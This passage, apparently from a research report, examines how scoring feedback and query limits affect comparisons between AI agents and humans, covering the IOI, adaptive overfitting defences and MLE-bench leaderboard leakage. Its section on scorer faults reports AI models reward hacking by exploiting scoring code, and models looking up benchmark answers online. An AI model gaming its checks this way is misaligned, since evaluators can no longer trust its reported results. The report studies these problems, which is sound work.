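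Agents called the tool only 1.7 to 4.6 times per run on average, depending on the model and the task. On RNA folding, Step-3.7-Flash never called it in about half of its runs. Agents seem to have used the tool mostly to check their work. Without it, they checked only the format of their answer in about three quarters of runs. The share of runs in which they compared the answer with some reference roughly tripled when they had the tool. Qwen-122B overestimated its own score by an average of 0.093 of the gap without the tool, and this error fell to 0.002 with it.

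An agent could also have misused the tool by changing individual answers until the score rose. Wiedmann and colleagues flagged a run as likely hill-climbing if the agent called the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeat calls came after it had edited files but run no code since the previous call. These criteria matched 210 runs, or 4.4 per cent. Most were on the galaxy task, where one agent called the tool 111 times while adjusting the last step of its calculation.

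The researchers report that leaving out the flagged runs barely changes the results. This is true for Qwen-122B, whose share of the gap closed falls from 0.923 to 0.922, but Step-3.7-Flash's share falls from 0.889 to 0.878, so its gain with the tool drops from 0.024 to 0.013. Almost half of that model's gain therefore comes from about one in fifteen of its runs on these tasks. The rule for flagging runs also misses agents that hill-climb by changing their code, because they run code between calls.

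### Why these two experiments disagree

The agents made very different numbers of queries. In SuperTux they could test up to 40,000 lists, and the Super Mario Land agent got a new score every two seconds. Wiedmann and colleagues in effect measured the value of two to five queries per run. Their agents had little time for more, because running code took up more than half of a typical run, and on the DNA task each new attempt could mean training the specialist model again.

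The SuperTux agents also had far more room to improve. Their seed took about 5.5 times as long as the human record, whereas the scientific agents had already closed more than 80 per cent of the gap without the tool. On the galaxy task, agents given a full recipe for running the specialist already matched its score every time, so a scorer could not help them.

The tasks also differ in how much agents could find out without the scorer. An agent that edits button presses often cannot know whether a jump will clear an obstacle until the game replays the presses. On the galaxy task, agents could check a method on a set of labelled examples. *SpeedrunBench* includes a similar case with Astray, a maze game. None of the agents in the Astray runs had the extra tests, but some could read the game's code. Those agents could load the maze and simulate it themselves, which is almost as good as having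 a scorer.

Finally, agents can learn from a score that a result is poor without learning how to improve it. On the astronomy questions, the language model behind the agents could answer 96.7 per cent correctly on its own, and the specialist only 67.1 per cent, yet nearly every agent used the specialist. With the scoring tool, agents could see that they were getting only about 70 per cent right, but their average accuracy rose by just two to four percentage points. To improve much more, they would have had to drop the specialist, which few seem to have considered. In SuperTux, by contrast, an agent that tests thousands of variations can find a better route without first understanding what is wrong with the old one.

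### Submission limits at the programming olympiad

An older experiment by OpenAI comes closer to measuring selection alone. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the results, and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) described the method. The model, o1-ioi, had extra training in programming and took part in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) under the contestants' conditions, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. The IOI divides each problem into subtasks and counts a contestant's best score on each subtask across all submissions, so another submission can never lower the total.

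The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 of them to submit. OpenAI also calculated what the system would have scored with other choices.

| Programs submitted per problem | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| 50, chosen at random | 156 |
| 50, chosen by the system | 213 |
| 10,000 | 362.14 |

The official score of 213 points put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile of contestants. With 10,000 submissions, the same model scored 362 points and would have just won gold, since the threshold was about 360. The additional 149 points came from selection, because the system did not use the scores to write better programs.

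The result with 50 submissions depended heavily on how well the system could judge its own programs. It wrote 256 test inputs for each subtask, ran all the candidate programs on them and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using these tests, the contest's public examples and a learned scoring function. In effect, it built a rough scorer that it could query without limit. Choosing submissions this way scored 57 points more than choosing them at random, which is about 28 per cent of the 206-point gap between choosing at random and submitting everything.

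OpenAI later ran its model o3 on the same six problems with 50 submissions each, and it scored 395.64, more than o1-ioi had scored with the larger limit. The system wrote about 1,000 candidates per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 often checked a solution by writing a slow but simple second program and comparing their outputs. Switching from o1-ioi to o3 at the 50-submission limit added 183 points, while giving o1-ioi 200 times as many submissions added 149.

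Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, made a similar comparison on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b. The model wrote 5,000 programs for each subtask. Submitting a random 50 per problem scored 300.10. When the model compared programs in pairs, in a kind of tournament, and submitted the highest-ranked ones, it scored 446.75, enough for gold. Ranking the programs took about as much computation as writing them. The quality of the ranking mattered more as the number of candidates grew, because the gap between the score with 50 submissions and the score with unlimited submissions widened.

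Results within the official limit have kept rising. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a much smaller open-weight model that reached 439.28 points on the 2025 problems within 2,000 generated programs and could reach 507.66 within 5,000. With 50 submissions per problem, the system that Ginsburg and colleagues ran at the 2026 IOI outscored every human contestant. The submission cap that had held o1-ioi to a middling result no longer keeps AI systems below the best people, although these systems still write far more programs than they submit.

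### Getting more from the same number of scores

The system at the 2026 IOI used its scores to write better programs. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and then showed the model the subtask scores along with three of the earlier programs. In the fifth and last round, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the ten that ranked highest on its own tests. Ginsburg and colleagues measured how feedback affected the results of a small and a large model on the 2025 problems, using a simpler version of the system that wrote up to 200 programs in every round.

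| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| After one round (10 submissions) | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| After five rounds (50 submissions) | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| 200 independent programs, all scored | 461 | 505 |

With feedback, 50 scored programs did about as well as 200 without it. The comparison isn't exact, because the five rounds involved writing up to 1,000 programs and choosing which ones to submit. The gain from the first round to the fifth also reflects both feedback and selection from more submissions. Even so, the result suggests that the number of queries alone is a poor measure of how much an agent gained from a scorer. The large model was slightly behind after one round and 34 points ahead after five, which suggests that it made better use of the scores.

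The amount of information in each score also seems to matter. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the judge only reports whether a program solves the whole problem. On the 2025 problems, the large model improved from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 in two rounds, then stopped improving. Ginsburg and colleagues suggest that pass/fail results gave the models less useful feedback than the IOI's subtask scores.

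*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) kept the amount of evaluation fixed and changed its quality. It used the search system ShinkaEvolve to improve an agent's harness, scoring each candidate on a limited number of test questions. Choosing these questions at random, instead of picking the most informative ones, caused the largest average drop in performance across four benchmarks. Final test results also fell on every benchmark when the researchers skipped an extra round of evaluation for the leading candidates. Two agents with the same query budget may therefore have very different access to useful feedback.

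Removing feedback can make results much worse, but these experiments often remove other things too. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes simple rules for scoring patients, tests them on data and revises them. When the researchers replaced this loop with a single language model that had no tools or feedback, results fell by about 2.8 standard deviations, compared with about one for milder changes. The single model also lacked the checks that kept out invalid rules, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from missing feedback. The small comparison by Huai and colleagues isolates the effect of feedback better because it hid only the later results from the agent.

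### The size of the effect, and the missing human experiment

The three main experiments use different units, but each has a natural target: the human record in SuperTux, the specialist's score in the scientific tasks, and full marks at the IOI. The table shows how much of the remaining gap to that target the extra access closed.

| Experiment | Scored attempts with less access | Scored attempts with more access | Share of remaining distance removed |
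|---|---|---|---|
| SuperTux from a slow seed, four models | 200 | up to 40,000 | 93–98% |
| Scientific tasks, Qwen-122B | 0 | about 3 on average | 57% |
| Scientific tasks, Step-3.7-Flash | 0 | about 3 on average | 18% |
| o1-ioi at the 2024 IOI | 50 per problem | 10,000 per problem | 39% |

The targets are not equally hard to reach, so the percentages give only a rough idea of scale, but they still rule out a simple conversion from queries to points. About three calls to a scoring tool removed a larger share of the distance to the target for Qwen-122B than a 200-fold increase in submissions did for o1-ioi. The first few scores can reveal that a method does not work at all, while thousands more help mainly when many small variations are worth trying or when the agent is stuck with a bad start. To correct an equal-time comparison for the agent's extra queries, a researcher would have to measure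 their effect on that task.

Such a correction also requires knowing how much people would gain from extra queries, but none of these experiments varied people's access. The speedrunners could make as many attempts as they liked, the IOI contestants always had 50 submissions per problem, and the scientific tasks had no human participants.

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) reverses the usual imbalance by giving GPT-5.5 one submission and no feedback on IOI problems for which contestants had 50 submissions. On Prisoner Challenge, which is scored out of 100, the model scored 28.60 points more than the average contestant and about ten fewer than the average gold medallist. It scored below the average contestant on Message and Migrations. The paper did not also test it with 50 submissions, so it is unclear how much the single attempt lowered the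 model's scores.

A higher limit would probably change little for people. Fifty submissions on each of six problems come to 300 in ten hours, or one every two minutes. To use 10,000 per problem, a contestant would have to submit 100 programs a minute, so only a machine could have gained the 149 points that o1-ioi did from the higher limit. Testing a lower limit would be more informative. If a limit of five submissions per problem reduced contestants' scores about as much as an agent's, the scorer would be helping both about equally, and an equal-time comparison would need less correction than the agent's query count suggests.

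## When repeated queries make the score misleading

In the SuperTux and IOI experiments, a higher score was a real improvement. A score estimated on a finite test set is less reliable, and it becomes even less reliable with each query, because each one gives the participant a little information about the test examples. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore says that the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the analysis is over.

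### How fast the error grows

Suppose a participant prepares k solutions before seeing any scores, and the scorer measures the accuracy of each on the same n randomly chosen examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one measured accuracy is wrong by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k is wrong by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

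ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5 per cent, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one solution, 2.2 for 400 and 2.7 for 40,000. The margin grows with √(log k/n), where k is the number of solutions and n is the number of examples. A large test set can therefore reliably score a huge number of solutions, provided that the participant chose them all in advance.

The calculation fails once the participant uses earlier scores to choose later solutions. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a solution chosen independently of the test examples, and the scores contain information about those examples. A bound still holds if it covers every solution the participant might have submitted. These solutions form a tree, in which each possible score for one submission leads to a different next submission. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so after k queries the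 tree has roughly n^k branches. The logarithm of n^k is k ln n, so the error bound grows with √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Going from 400 queries to 40,000 therefore multiplies the margin by ten, compared with an increase of only about a fifth for solutions fixed in advance.

### Raising a score with random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that produces an error of this size, so the faster growth is not just a weakness of the proof. The version below differs slightly from the one in the paper. The test set has n examples, each with a secret label of 0 or 1, and the participant never looks at the examples.

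1. The participant submits k sets of random labels and notes the score of each.
2. If a set scores below 50 per cent, the participant flips all its labels, so that 49.6 per cent becomes 50.4.
3. For each example, the participant takes a majority vote of the k sets and submits the result.

With n = 10,000 examples, the accuracy of a random set of labels has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, or half a percentage point. After the flipping, every set scores at least 50 per cent, and the average is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations above that. Each set therefore labels any given example correctly with probability about 0.504.

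One such vote is almost worthless, but 400 of them add up. The expected number of correct votes on an example is 201.6, with a standard deviation of 10, and the majority is right if more than 200 votes are. That happens with probability Φ(0.16), or 56.3 per cent. In general, the reported accuracy is

Φ(√(2/π) · √(k/n)) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n),

where the approximation holds when k is much smaller than n. The table compares the attack with simply keeping the best of the k random sets.

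| Random sets submitted (k) | Score of the best single set | Score of the majority vote | Accuracy of either on other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 51.1% | 52.0% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 69.3% | 50% |

The best single set gains only from selection. The majority vote scores much higher because it also uses information about the labels from the other scores. Blum and Hardt keep only the sets that score at least 50 per cent, which halves the number of votes and would give about 54.5 per cent with 400 queries. They tried the attack on 12,000 labels, of which the scorer used 4,000. The reported score rose quickly, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

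Ordinary hill-climbing by an honest competitor can leak information in the same way as submitting random labels. Whenever a participant keeps a change that raised the score by luck, the solution fits those particular test examples slightly better. The number of queries limits how much the solution can overfit this way. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a scoring tool, the agents mostly made two to five queries per run, too few to learn much about the test labels.

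### Scorers that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best. Stated in terms of accuracy, it works as follows:

1. The organisers choose a step size η, such as one percentage point.
2. The scorer computes the accuracy of each submission on the test set.
3. If the accuracy beats the participant's best reported score by more than η, the scorer rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best.
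4. Otherwise, the scorer repeats the old best score.

The Ladder stops the random-label attack almost completely. Suppose the first set scores 50 per cent and η is one point. About nine of the next 399 sets will score above 51 per cent, but the participant learns of only the first. Another set would have to score above 52 per cent to be reported, and the chance that any of the remaining sets does so is about 1 in 80. The participant ends up with two slightly informative sets instead of 400.

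The proof again counts branches. The reported score can rise by η only about 1/η times, so all of the scorer's answers can be recorded in roughly (1/η) log k bits by listing the times of those rises and the new values. The resulting statistical error is about √(log k/(ηn)), and rounding adds an error of about η. These two errors are equal when η is about (log k/n)^(1/3), which is also the size of the error that Blum and Hardt guarantee. They prove that no method can do better than order (log k/n)^(1/2), even for solutions fixed in advance.

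However, the participant gets less useful feedback. A real improvement of half a point looks the same as no improvement, so an agent that progresses by many small steps cannot tell which ones helped. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own step size. It compares the new solution with the previous best on each example, and requires a smaller gain when the two make nearly the same mistakes. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking barely changed.

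The Ladder gives less protection against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel copies of an agent would pose the same problem if each had its own record of best scores and the copies shared what they learned.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed in the same year, relies on random noise. The participant has full access to a training set but can query the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

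1. The organisers set a threshold T, such as 0.01, and a budget B.
2. For each query, the algorithm computes the solution's average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training score. The participant learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out score with fresh noise added, and reduces B by one.
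5. When B reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise makes the answers depend very little on any single held-out example, so the participant cannot reconstruct the labels. Only queries that expose overfitting count toward the limit. The total number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that expose overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

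These guarantees hold for any strategy, but they require a lot of data. To keep 400 answers within five percentage points of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, the constants in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem require about 6.4 million held-out examples per unit of budget. If the 400 solutions were fixed in advance, about 1,900 examples would be enough under Hoeffding's inequality. An organiser with 10,000 examples could still run Thresholdout, but would have to rely on its performance in practice rather than on the theorem.

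### What happened when people reused test sets

By 2019, researchers had reused some popular test sets for about a decade, and theory suggested that published scores might be badly inflated. Two studies from that year found that reuse had done much less damage than expected. Both covered models that people designed, before language-model agents could do this work.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle shows contestants a score on one part of the test data and ranks them at the end on another, so the difference between the two scores estimates the overfitting. The average difference was within two percentage points in most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger differences, but each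 had an obvious problem, such as a test set of around 100 examples or a split that was not random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

They did find some signs of overfitting. Large gaps between the two scores were more common than chance alone would explain, especially among the top 10 per cent of submissions. But the gaps were small in absolute terms, at around one percentage point in the most popular contests.

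Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that reuse of the old ones was an unlikely cause of the drop. If researchers had been overfitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning, but the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10, one of the best models fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, and an early one from 88.5 to 77.5. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

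People might overfit less than the theory allows for several reasons. Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, and the photo-quality contest had only about nine submissions per team. Blum and Hardt point out that people are in effect following the Ladder when they use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats their old one. Similarity between models also helps, as the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) indicates. When two models fail on mostly the same examples, luck affects both scores alike and has less influence on which one looks better.

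An agent running an automated search loses some of this protection. It can make hundreds of queries, compared with a team's nine, and a simple hill-climbing loop keeps any change that raises the score, however slightly. But its solutions are still likely to resemble one another, and a language model usually proposes changes that make sense for the task rather than random ones.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed an older form of automatic search, in which programs look for the best settings of a learning algorithm by repeatedly scoring them on validation data (data set aside for choosing between models). About 60 per cent of runs showed no harm from over-optimising the validation score, but the other 40 per cent or so did.

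Score inflation from tuning on the test set cancels out in a comparison only if each side did a similar amount of tuning. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) suggests that researchers assume it cancels out when they compare models that were all tuned on the test data. That assumption can't be relied on when the agent makes 58 queries and the person makes six.

### Validation and test scores in long agent searches

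The most detailed measurements for agents come from Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. They built a test environment called AIRA-dojo and ran agents for 24 hours on each of 22 contests from MLE-bench. The agents wrote programs to train models, scored each model on validation data and submitted the one with the highest score. The researchers then measured the share of runs that did well enough to earn a Kaggle medal on test data the agents never saw.

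For AIDE, an agent that always works on its best program so far, the medal rate implied by the validation scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, while the real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Anyone who saw only the validation scores would have thought that the later hours were still improving the results.

When Toledo and colleagues then let the agents use the test scores both to guide the search and to choose the final program, medal rates rose by 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points, depending on the search method. When the agents searched with validation scores and used the test scores only for the final choice, the rates still rose by 9 to 13 points. For the two more elaborate search methods, this gain was as large as when the test scores also guided the search. The agents had therefore usually found a better program but failed to pick it.

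These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because the test scores contain luck too. Choosing the program with the highest test score and awarding medals by that same score is itself a best-of-k selection on a finite test set, so some of the 9 to 13 points would probably disappear on a third set of data.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) tested whether the agents were really overfitting. In the earlier system, each program split the data for validation in its own way and reported its own score. The researchers suspected that programs were getting the top scores through lucky splits and bugs in their scoring code. One bug gave perfect validation scores on any data and ruined the rest of the search.

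Their replacement fixes the split once for all programs. Agents train on 80 per cent of the labelled data. A separate program scores each solution on another 10 per cent, whose labels the agents cannot see, and these scores guide the search. The last 10 per cent is used only to choose the final solution. The table shows the average position that the agents would have reached in the rankings of 30 past Kaggle contests, where 100 means first place.

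| Time | Programs score themselves | Fixed, hidden scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 |

The agents gained nothing from the last 48 hours with self-reported scores but kept improving with fixed scoring. Choosing the final solution by its score on the 10 per cent that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing by the untouched 10 per cent, and test results kept rising either way. If the agents had been overfitting to that first 10 per cent, choosing by those scores should have worked worse and worse over time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise in the scoring, not memorisation of the data, caused the earlier decline.

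A fixed split helps because it scores every program on the same examples, which makes comparisons less noisy. If two models each have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and are scored on separate sets of 1,000 validation examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If they are scored on the same 1,000 examples, and exactly one model is right on 5 per cent of them, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. A search that compares hundreds of programs will therefore pick far fewer that win only by chance when the split is fixed.

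The experiment fixed the split, hid the labels and took the scoring away from the agents all at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. It also involved fewer queries than would be a concern in theory. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, an agent that runs one experiment at a time can score only about 1 to 20 programs a day on the heavier tasks. At that rate, eight agents running in parallel for three days would score between 24 and 480. They warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power. An agent that could score a small model every two seconds, as the Super Mario Land agent scored its button presses, would make over 100,000 queries in three days.

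### Faults in the scorer

An agent can also get a high score by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program, for example by interfering with the scoring code or finding a case that it fails to check. This can happen even when the scorer is exact and doesn't rely on a limited sample of examples. The false score will persist on any amount of new data if the same program does the scoring. The Ladder and the reusable holdout don't protect against this problem.

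Unlimited queries make these faults easier to find, as with the missing check in the database-scheduling task. They also help an agent that deliberately looks for a loophole, since it can try one idea after another and see from the score which works.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 used exploits in 0.7 per cent of runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the scorer may make it easier to bypass and may also prompt the model to try. But it notes that the RE-Bench tasks used a different harness and may be harder. METR also searched for exploits differently on the two collections. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of a visible scorer. Doing so would require running the same tasks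 with the scorer shown and hidden.

People were paid more for better scores on METR's tasks, yet METR knew of only one case in which a person exploited the scorer as the models did. METR says that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did so. An undetected fault in a scorer is therefore likely to favour the agent in a comparison with people. METR tries to exclude successful exploits from its reported results, but says that it may miss some.

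Later work found similar behaviour in commercial coding agents. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to measure it, recorded explicit exploits by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model that reviewed the agents' work detected the clear cases very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. A review by NIST, the US standards institute, describes a related shortcut in which models searched the internet for answers to benchmark questions. When the evaluation company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of these benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent.

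### Gains that last and gains that vanish

When an agent finds a faster program in 10,000 tries, the improvement is real, apart from a little luck in the timing. If timings vary by 1 per cent from run to run, the best of 10,000 equally fast programs will appear almost 4 per cent faster than it is. Timing that program again removes the error.

A lead on a finite test set, by contrast, may be due entirely to chance. Suppose that a person trains six models and an agent trains 58, that all 64 have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and that their errors on a test set of 1,000 examples are independent. The person's best model will score about 81.6 per cent and the agent's about 82.9. The agent appears to win by 1.3 points, but both models would score about 80 per cent on fresh examples.

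## Comparing agents with past Kaggle contestants

Kaggle ranks contestants by their scores on finite test sets, so it limits how much they can learn from those scores. A contest usually lasts weeks or months, and contestants can often make up to five submissions a day. Each submission returns a score on one part of the test data, which Kaggle shows on a public leaderboard. Scores on the other part decide the result and stay hidden on a private leaderboard until the contest ends. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) explains that without this split, contestants could reconstruct the test labels by making enough submissions.

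A team that makes five submissions a day can collect about 450 public scores in a three-month contest, but no private ones. The ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had weaker protection. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

Kaggle's limit applies only to official scores. Contestants can set aside some of the labelled training data and score their models on it as often as their hardware allows.

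### From contests to a benchmark

OpenAI released *MLE-bench* in October 2024. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from 5,673 finished Kaggle contests, left out those run by community members, screened the remaining 586 by hand, and kept 75. For each one, they wrote a grading program and saved a copy of the private leaderboard. They chose the private leaderboard because they had found that submissions sometimes overfit to the public one.

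Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a contest ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually 10 per cent. To check that the new set resembled the old one, they compared the scores of the contest's example submission on both.

The grading program scores the agent's predictions on this test set, finds where the score would have ranked on the private leaderboard, and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules:

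| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

The main result is the share of attempts that earn any medal. In the original experiments, the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE harness, scored 16.9 per cent. By February 2026, several entries on the benchmark's leaderboard were above 60 per cent.

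Agents have 24 hours per contest. They may not look up solutions online, and their predictions must come from a model they have trained. During a run, they can use a tool to check whether their prediction file is valid as many times as they like. The tool runs the grading program but returns only a confirmation or an error message, so an agent that follows the official setup never sees a test score.

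### Who gains from each difference

| Condition | Kaggle contestant | Agent in MLE-bench | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official scores during the work | up to five a day | none | contestant |
| Time | weeks or months | 24 hours | contestant |
| Hardware | a free 16 GB graphics chip, or their own machines | a 24 GB graphics chip and 440 GB of memory | unclear |
| Methods and software | those of the contest's time | today's | agent |
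| Winning solutions | not yet public | may be in the model's training data | agent |
| Test data | Kaggle's private set | usually a new split of the training data | probably agent |

The first two rows don't show how much faster AIDE can iterate. It can write and score up to 500 programs in its 24 hours, while a Kaggle team would need 100 days to get 500 official scores. But AIDE scores its programs on validation data that it sets aside itself, and these scores can be noisy or wrong. The public leaderboard was a better guide for contestants, since Roelofs and colleagues found that public and private scores agreed closely in most contests.

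More time helped early agents only a little. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours and up to 5,000 programs per contest, its medal rate rose from 8.7 to 11.8 per cent. The number of medals fell at times during the run because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning program with a worse one. Hardware made no clear difference. GPT-4o earned medals in 9.1 per cent of attempts with no graphics chip, 8.7 per cent with one and 10.2 per cent with two. It apparently never tried to use the second chip, so this result is weak evidence of how much more capable agents would gain from one.

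Chan and colleagues also looked for signs that models remembered past contests. They rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests hard to recognise, and GPT-4o did about as well with the new descriptions (8.4 per cent) as with the originals (8.5 per cent).

A more recent case is harder to judge. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted scores for Cobra Agent, a system made by the company Dalpha. One contest, AI4Code, asks for a program that puts the shuffled cells of a computing notebook back in order. Cobra Agent scored between 0.855 and 0.861, just above the bronze threshold of 0.853, while no other agent had scored above 0.836. In the public discussion that followed, pjwb-hue read the code that Dalpha had published and listed six design features that it shared with the winning solution from 2022. The commenter did not allege cheating. The 2022 contestants had no such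 solution to learn from, but a language model trained on public Kaggle pages could, as the commenter pointed out, plausibly reproduce the approach.

The medal thresholds make all these differences harder to weigh. In a contest on recognising cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict the outcomes of machine-learning experiments, reports that a score of 0.99996 there beats 87.7 per cent of entries but earns no medal. It tests six versions of its agent three times each on 17 contests. Twelve produced no gold medal in any run, and nine produced no medal at all. It therefore bases its conclusions on the share of contestants that an agent beats. In a crowded contest, an agent that can see which of its programs scores just above the threshold has a large advantage over one that has to guess.

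### How test scores get into a run

MLE-bench runs on the researchers' own machines, where the test labels are also stored. Besides the official checking tool, the software includes a command that grades a single file and returns the score, the medal thresholds and any medal the file would earn. Nothing prevents a harness from calling this command during a run.

One way to use the result is as the fitness signal of an evolutionary search, the number that decides which programs the search develops further. A complaint filed on the code-hosting site GitHub as issue 138 describes this in the published code of FM-Agent, a system from the Chinese company Baidu. According to the complaint, each program's fitness was

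f = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) + m,

where s is its score on the private test set, with the sign reversed if lower scores are better, and m is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term always lies between 0 and 1, so a program with a better medal always ranks higher. Such a search climbs towards the medal thresholds themselves, on the same examples that decide the result.

A harness can also use the medal only as a signal to stop, but this still changes what the medal rate measures. Suppose that a contest has 1,000 test examples, bronze requires an accuracy of 91.5 per cent, and every program the agent writes has a true accuracy of 90 per cent. The measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.95 points, so a single program earns bronze about 6 per cent of the time. If the programs' errors are independent and the run stops at the first medal, the chance of a medal is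 69 per cent within 20 programs and 95 per cent within 50, even though no program is better than the others. The effect is smaller in practice because real programs make many of the same mistakes.

Stopping at a medal also prevents the agent from replacing a good program with a worse one, as AIDE sometimes did, provided that the harness submits the program that triggered the stop. Chan and colleagues measured how much several runs help when the medal results identify the successful one. If c out of n runs on a contest earned a medal, the chance that a random group of k runs includes at least one medal-winning run is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). Averaged over the contests, this chance was 34.1 per cent for o1-preview with eight runs, twice its rate with one.

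The best evidence on the size of the inflation comes from an experiment by Toledo and colleagues, in which using test scores only to choose the final program raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Telling an agent only whether a program would win a medal gives it much of the same information about which program to keep.

### The leaderboard dispute of 2026

Developers add their results to the MLE-bench leaderboard through pull requests, which are proposals on GitHub to change a project's files. Anyone can comment on them. In February 2026, hundredwz (2026) submitted a medal rate of 62.66 per cent for LoongFlow, another agent from Baidu, in the pull request *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*.

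A commenter, AtrixTang, objected that LoongFlow scored every new program against the test answers and used the result to steer its search. AtrixTang considered this data leakage, because Kaggle contestants have to choose their models without private scores, and wanted a separate track for such entries. Another commenter, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could tell whether entries with secret code did the same, and suggested showing on the leaderboard whether each entry used test feedback. A benchmark maintainer, joe-needham, replied that developers did not have to publish their code or full methods, but that the leaderboard had a column showing whether they had. The maintainer accepted the entry on 20 February without ruling on whether test feedback was allowed.

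At first the maintainers only labelled such entries. A version of the project's GitHub page, *mle bench*, from that period lists LoongFlow in the main table, below a system called Disarray with 77.78 per cent. Both have a tick in the "Known Leakage" column. According to a footnote, the maintainers add the tick when an entry's own authors note that their agent uses leaked test labels.

The maintainers later moved both entries to a list of additional submissions. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, which is very favourable to Baidu, dates the change to 23 March 2026. It says Disarray used yes-or-no feedback from the private test set and outside data, and had an error of exactly zero on GPS tasks. Faulty tasks may explain part of that. The maintainers list a contest on smartphone positions among their known problems, because files supplied with the test data make a perfect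 score trivial. Disarray's 77.78 per cent may therefore combine several advantages, which nobody outside the team can separate without its code.

The author of issue 138 then charged that the maintainers had moved two entries and left others that did the same. The table gives the medal rates and the complaint's account of each system:

| System | Medal rate | Use of test scores, according to issue 138 | List |
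|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.78% | reported by its own team; no public code | separate |
| LoongFlow | 62.66% | guided the search | separate |
| FM-Agent, later Famou-Agent (three entries) | 43.56%, 59.56%, 64.44% | guided the search | main |
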